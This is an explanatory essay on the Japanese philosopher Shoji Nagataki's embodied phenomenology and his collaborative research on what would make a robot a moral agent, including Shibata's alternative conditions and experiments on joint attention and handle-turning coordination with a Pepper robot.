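# Shoji Nagataki on robots, the body and moral standing

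## Who is Shoji Nagataki, and what does he say about mind and body?

Shoji Nagataki (長滝祥司) is a Japanese philosopher at Chukyo University who works on phenomenology, cognitive science and the relations between people and robots. He asks what a robot would need before people could accept it as a responsible member of society, and his answers start from the body. He does much of this work with others, developing the concepts with other philosophers and running the experiments with psychologists and engineers.

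Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it. Edmund Husserl founded it in the early twentieth century. Nagataki belongs to the branch that goes back to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961). Cheng (2026), in *Psychocerebrophenomenology*, credits Merleau-Ponty with showing that people always perceive through their bodily engagement with the world. This dependence on the body is usually called embodiment. What a creature can think, and what it can understand of others, also depend on the kind of body it has.

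### Career and books

Nagataki was a lecturer at Chukyo in 1997 and became a professor there in 2002, a post he still holds in 2026, according to his entry in the research-grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), *Nagataki Syoji*. The first of the 22 projects listed there, from 1997–98, dealt with Merleau-Ponty's late philosophy and the problem of relativism. In 1998 he published a chapter in English on how Husserl and Merleau-Ponty conceived of the world, according to the phenomenology bibliography *Shoji Nagataki*.

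Nagataki came to work on robots through Masayoshi Shibata, a philosopher at Kanazawa University. From 2004, Shibata led four projects in which Nagataki took part, on machines with consciousness and emotions, cognitive robotics, robots with intentions, and robots with personality. Nagataki then led his own project on robots and the origin of morality from April 2019 to March 2024. Shibata, by then emeritus, was a member of the project but dissented somewhat from the group's views. In *ロボットが道徳的行為者となるための３条件･･･もう一つのヴァージョン*, Shibata (2022) offered the group "another version" of its conditions for a robot to count as a moral agent. Nagataki's current project, for 2025–2027, aims at a "new physicalism".

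He has co-edited two collections. *現象学と二十一世紀の知* (Phenomenology in the 21st century, 2004) includes a chapter by the American philosopher of technology Don Ihde. *感情とクオリアの謎* (2008), which he edited with Shibata and Tadashi Mino, is about emotions and qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. In his own book, *メディアとしての身体* (The body as medium, 2022), he treats the body as an interface through which people deal with the world and with one another. He also wrote part of *心の哲学史* (2024), a history of the philosophy of mind.

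In the vocabulary of the morality project, a being's moral standing is its place in morality, as a moral agent, a moral patient or both. People can hold a moral agent responsible for what it does, and they can owe consideration to a moral patient. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a patient, since others can wrong it but nobody blames it for anything. 猪ノ原 (Inohara, 2022) recounts in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* that philosophers first asked whether people could ascribe responsibility to the robot itself, and only later did some ask about consideration for robots, or "robot rights".

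Nagataki works mainly on moral agency. Nagataki, Kashiwabata and colleagues ask in *A robotic study on the origin and future of morality* what a new moral theory would need for a society to accept intelligent robots as moral agents. They argue that sympathy or mercy towards a robot is not enough, and that people must also be able to hold it to account. In the 2021 report under the same title, Nagataki, Miura and colleagues write that philosophers lead the theoretical half of the project and empirical scientists lead the experimental half.

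### Cognitive phenomenology

Nagataki developed the view of the mind behind this work in a 2007 paper with Satoru Hirose, *Phenomenology and the Third Generation of Cognitive Science*. In the usual account, the first generation of cognitive scientists, from the 1950s on, saw the mind as something like a computer program that manipulates symbols according to rules. The second generation, the connectionists, replaced the rules with networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons, but still saw thinking as a process inside the head that converts inputs into outputs. Around 1990, a third generation began to look at the body and its surroundings instead. Nagataki and Hirose include the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Andy Clark in this group. The label "third generation" was already in use in Japan. researchmap's *Research Projects* lists a study from 2000–2001 that applied it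 to two theories, James J. Gibson's ecological psychology, in which perceivers pick up what their surroundings offer for action, and Francisco Varela's enaction theory, in which an organism brings forth its world by acting in it.

Nagataki and Hirose give the example of baseball outfielders, citing a 1995 study by McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser. To catch a fly ball, fielders run so that the ball seems to travel along a straight line in their view, and this brings them to the place where it comes down. This is simpler than estimating the ball's speed and angle and working out where it will land, which one could in principle do.

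A theory of the body explains such cases more easily than it explains filling in a tax return, and Nagataki and Hirose take this difficulty seriously. Critics say that neither the phenomenology of the body nor the third generation can account for higher cognition, that is, for explicit representations, conscious thought and language. Nagataki and Hirose accept that work on skilled coping, like that of Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher and critic of AI, covers only lower-level cognition. A full account must also explain behaviour that involves mental representations, and how the two kinds of cognition work together in one person.

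Their clue comes from developmental psychology, especially Michael Tomasello's work on joint attention. Towards the end of the first year, an infant begins to follow an adult's gaze to an object, so that both attend to it and the infant picks up something of what the adult intends. Perception then takes on what Nagataki and Hirose call a "quasi-public character". A cup, for example, is now there for both the infant and the adult, and a word can attach to it. Tomasello does not bring embodiment into this account, but Nagataki and Hirose want to add it, and so connect the perceiving body to shared attention, then to language, and then to thought. They rightly call this a research programme, because joint attention may well get a child to its first words, but the paper leaves most of the steps from there to a mathematical proof for others to explain.

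Nagataki still used the name "cognitive phenomenology" in *暗黙知の認知現象学的研究* (2020), the final report of a later project on tacit knowledge. He defines it there as the attempt to combine phenomenology, as a discipline of describing experience, with the experimental methods of cognitive science. He thinks both are needed, because a scientist who reduces the mind to physical and chemical states of the brain loses the everyday quality of experience, and a philosopher who only reflects on experience never gets a comprehensive account of it. He places this work within postphenomenology, the movement around Ihde that joins phenomenology to the philosophy of technology and the sociology of science.

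One of the experiments in the report shows what this means in practice. Occupational therapists can often tell a patient's state of mind from the way the patient moves, but find it hard to explain how. Nagataki planned to give several hundred people a questionnaire about anger, pick about ten from the two ends of the scale, film them at a practical task and show the films to therapists and laypeople. The viewers had to judge which people were prone to express anger and describe the movements that gave them away, while the researchers recorded the viewers' brain activity. The researchers were interested in brain areas associated with mirroring other people's actions, because earlier work had suggested that viewers trace the filmed movements with their own bodies as they judge. The team had data from 15 of the 30 viewers it wanted, six therapists and nine others, when the larger robot project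 absorbed the study. That is too few to be strong evidence, but the design pairs each viewer's description of a film with a measurement of their brain activity while watching it, which few philosophers of the body have done.

### Touch and the skin

In 2007, Nagataki and Hirose called Merleau-Ponty's late metaphysics "somewhat esoteric" and thought it unnecessary for explaining cognition. In *Touching the World as It Is* (2016), however, Nagataki makes that metaphysics the foundation of his account.

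Nagataki criticizes an account of perception that he finds in Descartes. Descartes compared the eye to a camera obscura, a dark room with a lens in one wall that projects an image of the outside onto a sheet. In this account, light from an apple reaches the retina, the nerves pass the pattern on to the pineal gland in the brain, and the mind takes it in there. But taking in an image is already a kind of seeing, so the mind becomes a little observer, or homunculus, who would need a dark room and an observer of its own, and so on without end. Nagataki traces the problem to dualism, because if mind and matter are different kinds of thing, something has to carry the image from one to the other, and Descartes cannot say what.

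Nagataki argues that brain science has traced the signal from the retina to the visual cortex but has not explained how the firing of neurons there amounts to someone's seeing an apple. Physicalism, the view that only physical things exist, does little better than Descartes on this point.

The computational theory of mind has a well-known reply to the homunculus problem, which Nagataki quotes from the philosopher Robert Wilson. An intelligent task can be broken down into simpler tasks, and those into simpler ones still, until the steps at the bottom need no intelligence. Computers work this way, and nobody looks for a homunculus inside them. Nagataki replies that a calculation can describe something that isn't itself calculating, such as the earth orbiting the sun. Following John Searle, he holds that a computer's states are about something only because people take them that way, so the user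 is the homunculus. This will not much trouble a computationalist, because Nagataki counts a thing as calculating only if it has motives and intentions, and that is the point in dispute.

He then proposes to do without the inner observer. On his view, the body itself perceives. Merleau-Ponty called the body a "natural self", which makes sense of its surroundings by what it can do in them, before any explicit thought. A smoker knows where the pipe in his hand is without working it out from the angles of his wrist, elbow and shoulder. A driver who meets another car on a narrow road does not compare the width of the gap with that of her car. These examples show only that people do not calculate consciously. Nagataki argues for the stronger conclusion that no calculation takes place, and finds it implausible that people perform calculations they cannot become aware of. Vision scientists routinely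 assume such calculations, and introspection cannot settle whether they occur.

On this account, the body can meet things directly because it is made of the same stuff they are. Nagataki calls this ontological homogeneity, and Merleau-Ponty spoke of "kinship". Touch fits this idea best, since a hand on a table touches it directly, with no picture in between. Merleau-Ponty accordingly described looking as a way of touching with the eyes. Yet Descartes had also compared seeing to touching, using the example of a blind man's cane, and Merleau-Ponty attacked him for it. Nagataki resolves this by arguing that the two men meant different things by touch. For Descartes, the cane transmits positions and angles, from which a geometer could work out the rest. Merleau-Ponty objected to this geometrical account of touch but kept the idea of direct contact.

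Nagataki bases his view of the self on touch. He locates the self on the body's surface and calls it the skin-self, whereas modern thinkers put it inside the body, and lately inside the skull. For support, he cites the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in whose evolutionary story sensation began with an amoeba-like creature wriggling at whatever touched its surface. He also cites Condillac's eighteenth-century thought experiment, in which a statue receives the senses one by one and cannot be sure of itself until it has touch. Finally, he notes that skin and brain grow out of the same layer of cells in the embryo. The embryology is suggestive but proves little, because two organs with a common origin can do quite different jobs.

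The important consequence for robots concerns other minds. Donald Davidson had raised the sceptic's question of why I should think your mental states are anything like mine if I know yours only through your behaviour and my own in some other way. Nagataki suspects Davidson of assuming that we infer other people's mental states, when we usually perceive them. For example, I see the anger in your face without deducing it from the position of your eyebrows. The same idea underlay his 2010–2012 project, whose summary, the *2012 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, holds that descriptions of a person's mental states from outside can contribute to a science of the mind. In *On Emotion and Embodiment*, Nagataki (2020) applies the bodily approach to the dispute over whether emotions are natural or cultural, and argues that the answer depends on which aspects of the body one looks at. Still, people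 hide and fake anger, so although understanding others may begin with perception, it must involve more than that. Nagataki himself later requires a moral agent to have an inner world that others cannot reach.

### What the body has to do with machines

Three claims about machines draw on this theory and are easy to confuse: that intelligence needs a body, that understanding other people needs a body like theirs, and that moral agency needs a body that can be harmed. A machine could be a counterexample to any one of these claims without disproving the other two.

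Writing on robots in 2018, Nicola Liberati and Nagataki cite Dreyfus's view that an AI meant to be human-like will fail unless it is closely tied to a human-like body. The language models of 2026 have no such body, yet they solve problems in mathematics and theoretical physics that used to be work for experts. Dreyfus's claim is therefore false as a thesis about intelligence in general. A defender can fairly reply that the claim is only about "human-like" AI, that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and that catching a fly ball is a different accomplishment. But this reply limits the thesis to one kind of intelligence. Language models also bear on the question Nagataki and Hirose asked in 2007 about how abstract thought develops from a body, because these systems do expert abstract work without ever having had one.

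Skill in physics calculations does not count against the claim about understanding other people, because such calculations do not test whether one can read a face. Liberati and Nagataki again base this claim on joint attention. A child can use its mother's gaze as a pointer because its own eyes work the same way, and they expect that similar bodies would likewise give people and robots clues to what the other perceives and intends. It is less clear whether the similarity is strictly necessary. People read dogs tolerably well, though human and dog bodies are only partly alike, which suggests a matter of degree. It would count heavily against the claim if a machine without a human-like body could follow people's intentions from their movements as well as other people do.

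No measure of ability, whether in physics or in reading faces, would settle whether something is a moral agent. Liberati and Nagataki adopt Jürgen Habermas's idea that moral rules protect beings who can be injured, in their bodies or as persons. They infer that a being acquires morality only if it is mindful of its own vulnerability and its dependence on others. A language model isn't harmed when it gets a calculation wrong, but whether that rules out responsibility depends on what responsibility requires.

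## What would make a robot a moral agent?

Liberati and Nagataki want robots to be moral agents for a practical reason. They see human history as a long struggle with vulnerability. Early humans were prey on the savanna and survived by cooperating. Farming later made food more reliable, and science and industry overcame many diseases. But these remedies brought new dangers, such as tooth decay from a starchy diet and type 2 diabetes from eating more and moving less. Robots with human-like intelligence could be the next such danger. Liberati and Nagataki argue that people can accept them as members of society only if they are moral agents with "a kind of humanity".

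Liberati and Nagataki say that people look for two things in a moral agent, but they go on to give three conditions. The being must be basically similar to us, it must differ from us in ways we cannot see into, and it must be mindful of its own vulnerability and its dependence on others. Much of their argument depends on vulnerability, which they add last.

### Similarity, common ground and otherness

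The argument starts from what a body lets its owner do. In an example from Gibson, a cliff offers both a path to walk along and a place to fall. Creatures with similar bodies find roughly the same opportunities and dangers around them, which helps each tell what the other perceives and intends. The main example is again the infant who follows its mother's gaze. Liberati and Nagataki infer that a robot needs a bodily structure and psychological abilities similar to ours to be a moral agent.

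This claim goes further than the example supports. Even if similar bodies help people read intentions, other things might too. Reading someone's intentions is also different from holding them responsible. One could connect the two by adding that people blame others mainly for what they meant to do, and so must be able to find out what that was. The argument would then support requiring a moral agent's intentions to be readable, whatever kind of body makes them so.

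Liberati and Nagataki next look for something deeper than a similar shape. Merleau-Ponty remarked that people see at once what a pipe, a spoon or a bell is for, even in a foreign culture. Newborn babies already grasp the basic meaning of a facial expression. Liberati and Nagataki explain both by ontological homogeneity, the idea that people are made of the same stuff as the world. This common ground lets people understand one another to some extent before they begin to interpret.

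Liberati and Nagataki use the skin to illustrate human vulnerability. Skin is thin, and wounds, radiation and germs reach the body through it, so anyone with a human body can be injured or fall ill. They add that if the world is made of the same stuff as the body, it is vulnerable too, and technology might end up committing "parenticide" against Mother Nature. Merleau-Ponty had written that modern technology could bring people face to face with an "absolute Other", which Liberati and Nagataki interpret as a being without any humanity, which can be evil for us. A robot that shared no common ground with people would be such a being, and could not be a moral agent.

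Taken literally, however, homogeneity excludes no robot. Steel and silicon belong to the world as much as skin does, so even a hammer would meet the condition, and in their 2020 report Nagataki and colleagues call both humans and robots natural beings. Vulnerability must therefore be the condition that excludes present-day robots, and it must mean more than being breakable, because robots break too. Present-day robots seem to have no stake in whether they break, since they feel no pain and have no life to lose.

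Besides similarity and common ground, responsibility also requires otherness, or alterity. A moral agent is irreplaceable in that nobody else can take over its responsibility. Liberati and Nagataki trace this irreplaceability to a rich inner world, a first-person perspective that others cannot access directly. They find much the same idea in Habermas, for whom the part of another person that I cannot reach limits how far I can use that person as an instrument. A machine that always does what people predict or require has no alterity, however well it works.

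In Liberati and Nagataki's everyday example, you and I agree to have lunch together, and at the restaurant you force me to eat something I had not expected. I lose the initiative, and I feel that you are someone other than me, with intentions I had failed to foresee. Liberati and Nagataki add that such moments can also be good for a relationship, because they help the two people reconfirm what they have in common.

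The lunch example shows how otherness feels, but it doesn't show that the other has an inner world, since a vending machine that drops the wrong drink surprises me too. An inner world also isn't enough to make something responsible, since a baby presumably has one and isn't responsible for anything it does.

Irreplaceability is an older idea than the paper with Liberati. In 2017 Nagataki gave a talk, listed by NII, called "Similarity and Alterity: How Machines Become Moral Agents". The same year, Nagataki, Shibata and colleagues (2017) addressed the question in *Robot as Moral Agent*, and they describe their approach in the subtitle as philosophical and empirical. Takashi Hashimoto, another member of the team, credits the idea of irreplaceability to Nagataki and others in a set of slides. Hashimoto (2018) explains that, in practice, a robot that does wrong would have to answer for it, and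 neither its programmer nor another robot could do so in its place.

Liberati and Nagataki concede that it is extremely difficult for robots to meet the conditions of similarity and homogeneity, and they think human-like vulnerability is impossible to build for now. They are unsure whether the obstacle is a technical problem of bio-engineering or a deeper metaphysical one. Living tissue and a sensitive skin might one day overcome it, but only if it is technical. They are a little more hopeful about the inner world, and write that if engineers could give robots one, people might regard them as moral agents "in some way".

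### The conditions of the morality project

The project on robots and the origin of morality needed conditions that experimenters could work with. In 2019 Nagataki and seven co-authors, all but one of them members of the team, published *Can Morality Be Ascribed to Robot?* In the project's 2019 report, he and his colleagues list death and vulnerability among the properties that people would have to share with beings unlike themselves. They suggest that studying these properties could show how deeply people and robots might share a life.

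The reports for 2020 and 2021 list three conditions: bodily isomorphism (having a body of the same form), irreplaceability, and consideration for fragility. The first concerns how people and robots can understand each other, and the second concerns what kind of being the robot is. The third is a moral demand about how one being treats another.

Two of these differ from their counterparts in the 2018 argument with Liberati. The robot then had to share human vulnerability, whereas now somebody has to be considerate of fragility. This is much easier to satisfy, because a robot that nothing can hurt could still lift a frail patient gently. The Japanese phrase, 壊れやすさへの配慮, would also fit people who take care of a robot that breaks easily. On either reading, the requirement is now an attitude rather than a shared nature.

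In 2020 Nagataki and colleagues used experiments to study irreplaceability as a question about the relationship between a robot and its user. But a worn toy rabbit can be irreplaceable to a child without having an inner world or being responsible for anything. An experiment on how people value a particular robot therefore tests a different idea of irreplaceability from the one in the argument about responsibility.

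In its theoretical work, by contrast, the team considered a more demanding requirement for a robot's inner world. In the 2020 report, it planned to examine whether phenomenal consciousness, or qualia, is necessary for moral agency. By the following year, Nagataki and colleagues had looked for an ontological basis on which an artefact could have phenomenal consciousness.

These conditions are also in some tension with the purpose of the grant. KAKEN's *2019 Fiscal Year Comments on the Screening Results*, the funder's summary of the project, calls for fundamentally rethinking ideas such as life and death or good and evil, because they rest on the conditions of human existence. The first item on the list, having a body like ours, keeps one of those human conditions in place.

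### Shibata's other version

Shibata presented his alternative at a project meeting in October 2022. He does not believe in moral facts. He thinks morality began as rules that human groups made for themselves, which came to seem natural only because members internalized them. He therefore considers people free to design a new moral community with robots, and even with aliens if they ever meet any. He would also like morality, as a system of restraints and commands, to have as little force as possible. Shibata adds that people can accept his conditions without sharing this outlook.

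His condition about the body is that people must be able to communicate with the candidate. He rejects human appearance as a criterion because people are far too ready to see a mind wherever they see a face. Viewers of Disney films, for example, readily respond to a smiling coffee cup as a friend. If resemblance were the test, a remote-controlled android could pass on looks alone, without anyone checking the other conditions. Shibata prefers to treat strange bodies as normal. He mentions the thousand-armed Kannon, a Buddhist figure of compassion, and the limbless Daruma doll. Both may be moral agents whatever they look like, and he thinks even stranger ones are possible.

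Communication sets some limits on the candidate, which Shibata draws from Davidson's work on how one could interpret a complete stranger. The candidate should have roughly our senses, since it would be hard to exchange intentions with a bat that perceived only ultrasound. It cannot be as large as the Andromeda nebula or as small as a hydrogen atom. It must not take centuries to answer a simple question, and it must be able to respond repeatedly, because we may have only imagined a single reply. Shibata calls the condition a bodily one because these limits depend on what human bodies happen to be able to do.

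The choice of Davidson matters because Nagataki had criticized him for treating other minds as something we infer. Having a face helps a robot if we perceive anger directly in faces, but many kinds of body will do if we work out what others mean from repeated exchanges. Shibata counts even a program running on a computer with some means of output as embodied. A language model would therefore come close to meeting his bodily condition, though it fails Nagataki's completely.

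Shibata's other two conditions are a first-person perspective and autonomy. A first-person perspective is a world that only its owner can experience, such as how an ice lolly tastes to the friend who is eating it. To be autonomous, an agent must act from its own desires and beliefs without another agent's coercion. It must also believe that it does so, and ideally be able to explain itself. Dogs and cats meet only the first of these two requirements. Shibata thinks they cannot bear responsibility because they do not understand that the reasons for their behaviour lie in their own desires and beliefs.

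Nagataki does not think that acting on a program rules out moral agency for a robot. Dogs and cats ultimately follow their instincts, and people cannot rewrite all of theirs. In his view, a robot that knows it acts on its own desires and beliefs can be responsible even if everything it does accords with its program. Ideally, it could also rewrite the parts of its program it can access, so even a robot built to obey Asimov's three laws of robotics might one day discard them.

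Shibata's most radical claim is that how far a being meets either condition depends on how people regard it. Nobody knows exactly what kind of perspective a fish or an insect has, and he thinks "we don't know" is the correct answer, because the matter rests on everyday intuitions about minds. He even finds it useful that the inner world is hidden. If someone bumps into me on a railway platform and I stumble and knock a stranger onto the tracks, my body caused the fall but I did nothing wrong. If I push the stranger on purpose, the act is mine, and in treating it as mine, people assume that I made the final decision where they cannot see.

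Consideration for vulnerability comes last and is only an extra. Shibata imagines a "super-Spartan" society that gives little weight to mutual help and pushes the weak to the margins. He would not want to live there, but he thinks it would still be a moral community if most of its members accepted it. Consideration for others depends on being able to think "if I were that person", and he believes education can strengthen this ability. When people imagine themselves in someone else's place, they can draw only on their own experience of pain and weakness, or of joy.

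### Does the vulnerability have to be real?

Liberati and Nagataki support their demand for vulnerability with Habermas's idea that moral rules protect beings who can be injured. But that idea only requires that there be someone to protect, not that everyone who must obey the rules can be injured too. If an invulnerable robot crushed a child's hand, it would have done something terrible, and the fact that it could not be injured itself would not excuse it.

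A better case could start from blame. Holding people responsible partly means exposing them to reproach, loss of trust and punishment, which has a point only if they can lose something they care about. People could repair or switch off a robot with no such stake, but it is hard to see how they could punish it. This argument requires that things can go badly for the robot, but not that it have thin skin or a human lifespan.

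Shibata gives Nagataki further support, perhaps unintentionally. If agents understand the suffering of others by drawing on their own, a robot that had never suffered would have little basis for understanding it. It might meet Shibata's conditions for moral agency but be unable to show the consideration he hopes for. Vulnerability would then be necessary for being a good member of the community he wants, though not for belonging to it.

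Looking vulnerable is not enough to make a robot a moral agent. Elderly people hug and stroke Paro, a soft therapy robot shaped like a seal, and sometimes cherish it as a being in need of care. Liberati and Nagataki say that people treat it as if it were a moral subject, "if not a moral agent". Its apparent fragility can make people protective, but nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

Nagataki's requirement of an inner world is harder to apply, because by his own description nobody else can reach that world. This alone does not refute the requirement, since courts make guilt depend on a defendant's intention, which is also hidden, and judge it from indirect evidence. But a court already knows that human beings have intentions and only has to find out which one the defendant had, whereas we don't know whether robots have any. Nagataki's view that we see anger in a face does not help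 much either, because an engineer can make a robot's face look angry for any reason.

Inohara describes the relational approach to moral standing as a way around a rather hopeless inquiry into whether robots are sentient or conscious. Shibata avoids that inquiry in a similar way for moral agency, but he does not leave everything to people's attitudes. He calls it a mistake to accept a remote-controlled android as a moral agent because of its looks, which implies that something besides looks matters. Here that is autonomy, and one can check for it by looking for an operator, whereas no comparable discovery would expose a mistaken belief in a robot's inner life.

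This makes Shibata's account easy to abuse. A company whose robot had injured someone would be glad if the public held the robot responsible, and it could build the robot to talk fluently about its desires and beliefs. Shibata himself describes a remote-controlled robot that wrongly believes it is autonomous and explains its behaviour as if it were. Nagataki's requirement at least gives the victim a reason to object that there may be nobody in the machine to blame. Shibata has the better account of the body, since the argument from similarity needs communication. But he makes it easy to ascribe an inner world to a robot by giving up most of what made an inner world important for responsibility.

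### Pigs, cyborgs and metasapiens

NII lists three essays that Nagataki published in *Modern Times* in 2023. Two are titled, in translation, "When robots become moral agents" and "The pig was put on trial: when non-humans were called to moral account". European courts tried pigs, mostly in the late Middle Ages, and hanged some for killing children.

A pig is a good test of the conditions Liberati and Nagataki proposed in 2018. It bleeds and can die, and few people doubt that it feels pain. Its body is at least partly like ours, and it has a far better claim than any robot to common ground with us and to an inner world of its own. Yet hardly anyone today would hold a pig responsible for its actions. Liberati and Nagataki did not present their conditions as complete. A missing one may be that a moral agent must understand its own reasons for acting, which pigs, like Shibata's dogs and cats,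 do not.

The wider interest in non-human beings continued. In 2024 all eight members of the team, including Shibata, co-wrote *Towards a new moral conception for a society of diversity*, whose subtitle includes animals, intelligent machines "and beyond". Nagataki also spoke that year about an inclusive society for "metasapiens". In 2025 he and four others presented *Toward a Moral Theory for Society of Metasapiens*, and he gave his own talk on "diverse embodiment".

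In its 2021 report, the team gave a reason for looking beyond present-day robots. Nagataki and colleagues expect an overwhelming gap in ability between ordinary humans and the cyborgs and intelligent robots of the near future. They want a society that balances freedom and equality, and they fear that this gap would make equality difficult and might also endanger human freedom. Judging from the history of innovation, they do not think people can avoid the problem by controlling technology for human benefit alone or by stopping its progress. This conclusion is too hasty. For example, many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and the bans have largely held.

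In Shibata's super-Spartan society, people with weaker cognitive abilities are not full members and live at the edge of the community with infants and people with dementia. If robots do become far more capable than any human, all of us would be in that position among them. We would then have good reason to want care for the vulnerable to be a condition of moral agency rather than an extra, whether or not the robots were vulnerable themselves.

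## How do people come to see a mind or a moral agent in a robot?

Nagataki holds that people usually perceive one another's mental states in the body rather than inferring them. Experiments can test part of this claim, and also whether a robot's body has the same effect. His team first studied people watching other people, then replaced one of the people with a robot.

### Reading other people

In *On Emotion and Embodiment*, Nagataki distinguishes three ways of gaining access to a mind. He then discusses one of his team's experiments, which he thinks confirms that the body involved in emotion is social "even at the physical level". If he is right, sharing a feeling depends on more than how people interpret one another.

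Nagataki looked for physical signs of this in an unfinished study of how therapists and laypeople recognize anger-prone people on film. In *Cognitive phenomenology on tacit knowledge*, Nagataki (2020) explains that he measured blood flow in the viewers' brains with near-infrared light. This method locates brain activity only roughly, but it leaves viewers free to move along with the people in the films. He also planned to compare each therapist's number of correct answers with their age and years in the job.

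An answer counts as correct if it matches the filmed person's own questionnaire answers, so a viewer who noticed anger that the person had not admitted to would be wrong. The comparison with years in the job is the most interesting part, because it could show whether therapists learn to read anger or have the same ability as everyone else. Nagataki had arranged to test more therapists at a hospital that employs many, but the study became part of the robot project before that happened, and his report gives no scores for the viewers he had already tested.

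### Looking at the same thing

Joint attention is a simpler case than anger. Konno (2019), an engineer on the team, describes two people at a dinner table with a salt shaker between them. One looks at the salt because he wants it, and the other understands the look and hands it over. From 2011 to 2014, Shibata led a project that tried to produce such exchanges between a person and a robot. Nagataki was a member and co-wrote some of its conference papers.

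In *Toward constructing robots with intentional agency*, Shibata (2015) describes three levels of robot that the team set out to build. The simplest follows a person's gaze and uses its memory to look there for what it expects to find. A more advanced robot would infer what the person means to look at, and the most advanced would also notice the person's approval or disapproval and correct its guess. At every level, the robot plays the infant and the person plays the parent.

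For the main experiment, the team laid out cards numbered 1 to 12, so close together that it was hard to tell from a person's glance which one they meant. Ten people took part, in two groups. Those in one group showed the robot whether they liked, disliked or felt neutral about a number before looking at it. In the first round, the robot only reacted by reflex while the team recorded where people looked and what they liked. The team averaged these records over several people and gave them to the robot as a memory for the second round. After each exchange of looks in that round, a screen behind the robot also showed which number the robot had looked at.

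In the second round, the person and the robot looked at the same number more often, yet people thought the robot understood them less well. They also found it more human and more complex. Shibata suggests that people had assumed in the first round that the robot was looking where they were, and learned from the screen that it often wasn't. He concludes that a robot's intentions feel more real to people when it resists them than when it cooperates. This fits Nagataki's example of the unexpected lunch.

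The experiment cannot establish this conclusion, because the screen was not the only change. By the second round, people had also got used to the robot, and it had its new memory. With ten participants, these influences would be hard to separate even in a better design.

The team also wanted to know whether people respond to a robot's inner mechanism. Among participants who had shown the robot which numbers they liked, ratings of its intentions and friendliness tended not to fall in the second round. The team first credited the robot's richer inner mechanism, but Shibata reports that they found no difference in its behaviour between the two groups. Unless the result was due to chance, the procedure must have caused it. People may feel on better terms with a robot after telling it what they like, whatever it does with the information.

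### The coordinated motion task

In the 2016 report of *Philosophy of "mind and Society" through Making Robots with Personality*, Shibata, Nagataki and colleagues describe their next project, in which they planned to give a robot a personality through conversation. They named the robot Kaito and wrote dialogues in which it was either stubborn and pushy or obliging and indecisive. A third character, sceptical and anxious, was unfinished when Konno changed jobs, and the team put the dialogues on hold and turned to movement. They predicted that people would treat a robot as something they could judge morally if it could take turns of its own accord.

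Kaito was a Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank. In their 2017 poster, Nagataki and colleagues set out a design for 40 right-handed male students at a university in Japan. Each student would keep turning a handle and try to match its position to that of his partner's handle. The two could not talk, and each could choose his own speed and direction. If one suddenly reversed, the other could follow or refuse to follow, so the lead could pass back and forth. Nagataki and colleagues chose this kind of task because they see moving in time with others, as in dance or military drill, as one of the foundations of social relationships.

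The design had four groups. One would work with a human partner face to face, and a control group would work with a human partner back to back. The other two would work with Pepper, which moved according to either a "rich" or a "poor" mechanism. The rich mechanism imitated the complicated way people take turns. The poster describes the poor mechanism inconsistently, as random movement in one place and as simply tracking the student's movement in another.

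The difference matters because the team had two hypotheses. The first was that people ascribe more moral agency to a partner the better they can coordinate with it. The second was that people sense a hidden inner world in a partner when it makes an unexpected move on purpose, and that they demand more of it morally the richer that world seems. Comparing the rich robot with one that only tracks the student, which coordinates very well but never surprises him, would mainly test the effect of surprise. Comparing it with a random robot, which surprises him all the time but does not coordinate, would mainly test the effect of coordination.

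In *Can Robots be Moral Agents, Have Personality?*, Hashimoto, Konno and colleagues (2018) settle on the random version, in which one robot adapts its direction to the partner's movements and the other reverses at random. They predict that people will ascribe more morality to a partner the more closely the two synchronize. They also changed the instructions to ask only that participants reverse direction from time to time, so any synchrony would be spontaneous. When partners faced each other, a screen or a kind of sun visor hid their eyes from each other. This was a sensible precaution after the studies of joint attention, because it separates the effect of movement from that of gaze.

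### Blame and money

After turning the handles, participants judged their partner or shared money with them. The first task was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and someone can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one. Participants imagined that their partner had pulled the lever and said whether the partner deserved blame. Hashimoto and colleagues reason that people who blame the robot itself hold it responsible and so regard it as a moral agent.

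In the dictator game, a participant divides ¥1,000 between himself and a partner, who has no say. If the partner is a robot, a participant who thinks robots have no use for money can reasonably keep it all.

The ultimatum game is similar, except that the partner can refuse. Suppose a student proposes to keep ¥700 and give his partner ¥300. If the partner accepts, they get those amounts, and if the partner refuses, both get nothing. A partner who cared only about money would accept a single yen, and a student who expected this would keep ¥999. People hardly ever propose such a split, because they expect the other person to get angry and refuse. A generous offer to a robot would therefore suggest that the student expects something like anger from it.

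The roles are then reversed, and the partner proposes to keep ¥900 and leave the student ¥100. If the student refuses, he loses his ¥100 and his partner loses the ¥900. He gains no money by refusing, so his refusal makes most sense as a punishment, and people normally punish only those they hold responsible. But refusing a robot's offer is weak evidence that he holds the robot responsible. He may refuse out of annoyance, as people kick a car that won't start, and losing ¥900 doesn't punish a machine that has no use for money. If he accepts, he may think the robot can't be blamed, or he may just want the ¥100.

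A different weakness of the dictator game is that generosity shows at most that the student treats the robot as a moral patient, since giving money is a sign of concern for the partner. The trolley problem is the only task that includes a direct question about responsibility.

In the project's 2018 report, Shibata, Miura and colleagues give results for people who were face to face with a human partner, back to back with a human partner, or facing Pepper. The handles moved most closely together when the partner was Pepper. In the trolley problem, people tended to say that the robot had done something wrong and was responsible for it, to about the same degree as people judging a human partner back to back. They also shared money with the robot much as they did with people. Shibata and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people are beginning to regard robots as moral agents. They infer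 from the trolley answers that people did not think Pepper judged by reason alone.

These results give little support to the prediction about synchrony. Pepper synchronized best, yet people judged it like the control partner, who sat behind their backs. More importantly, the comparison had no second robot with a different mechanism, so nobody can tell whether turning the handles affected the answers. People might have blamed Pepper just as much if they had never moved with it. In their 2019 report, Nagataki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people ascribe morality to a machine even when the bodily synchrony is simple. People did synchronize with Pepper and ascribe morality to it, but this doesn't show that the synchrony caused the ascription.

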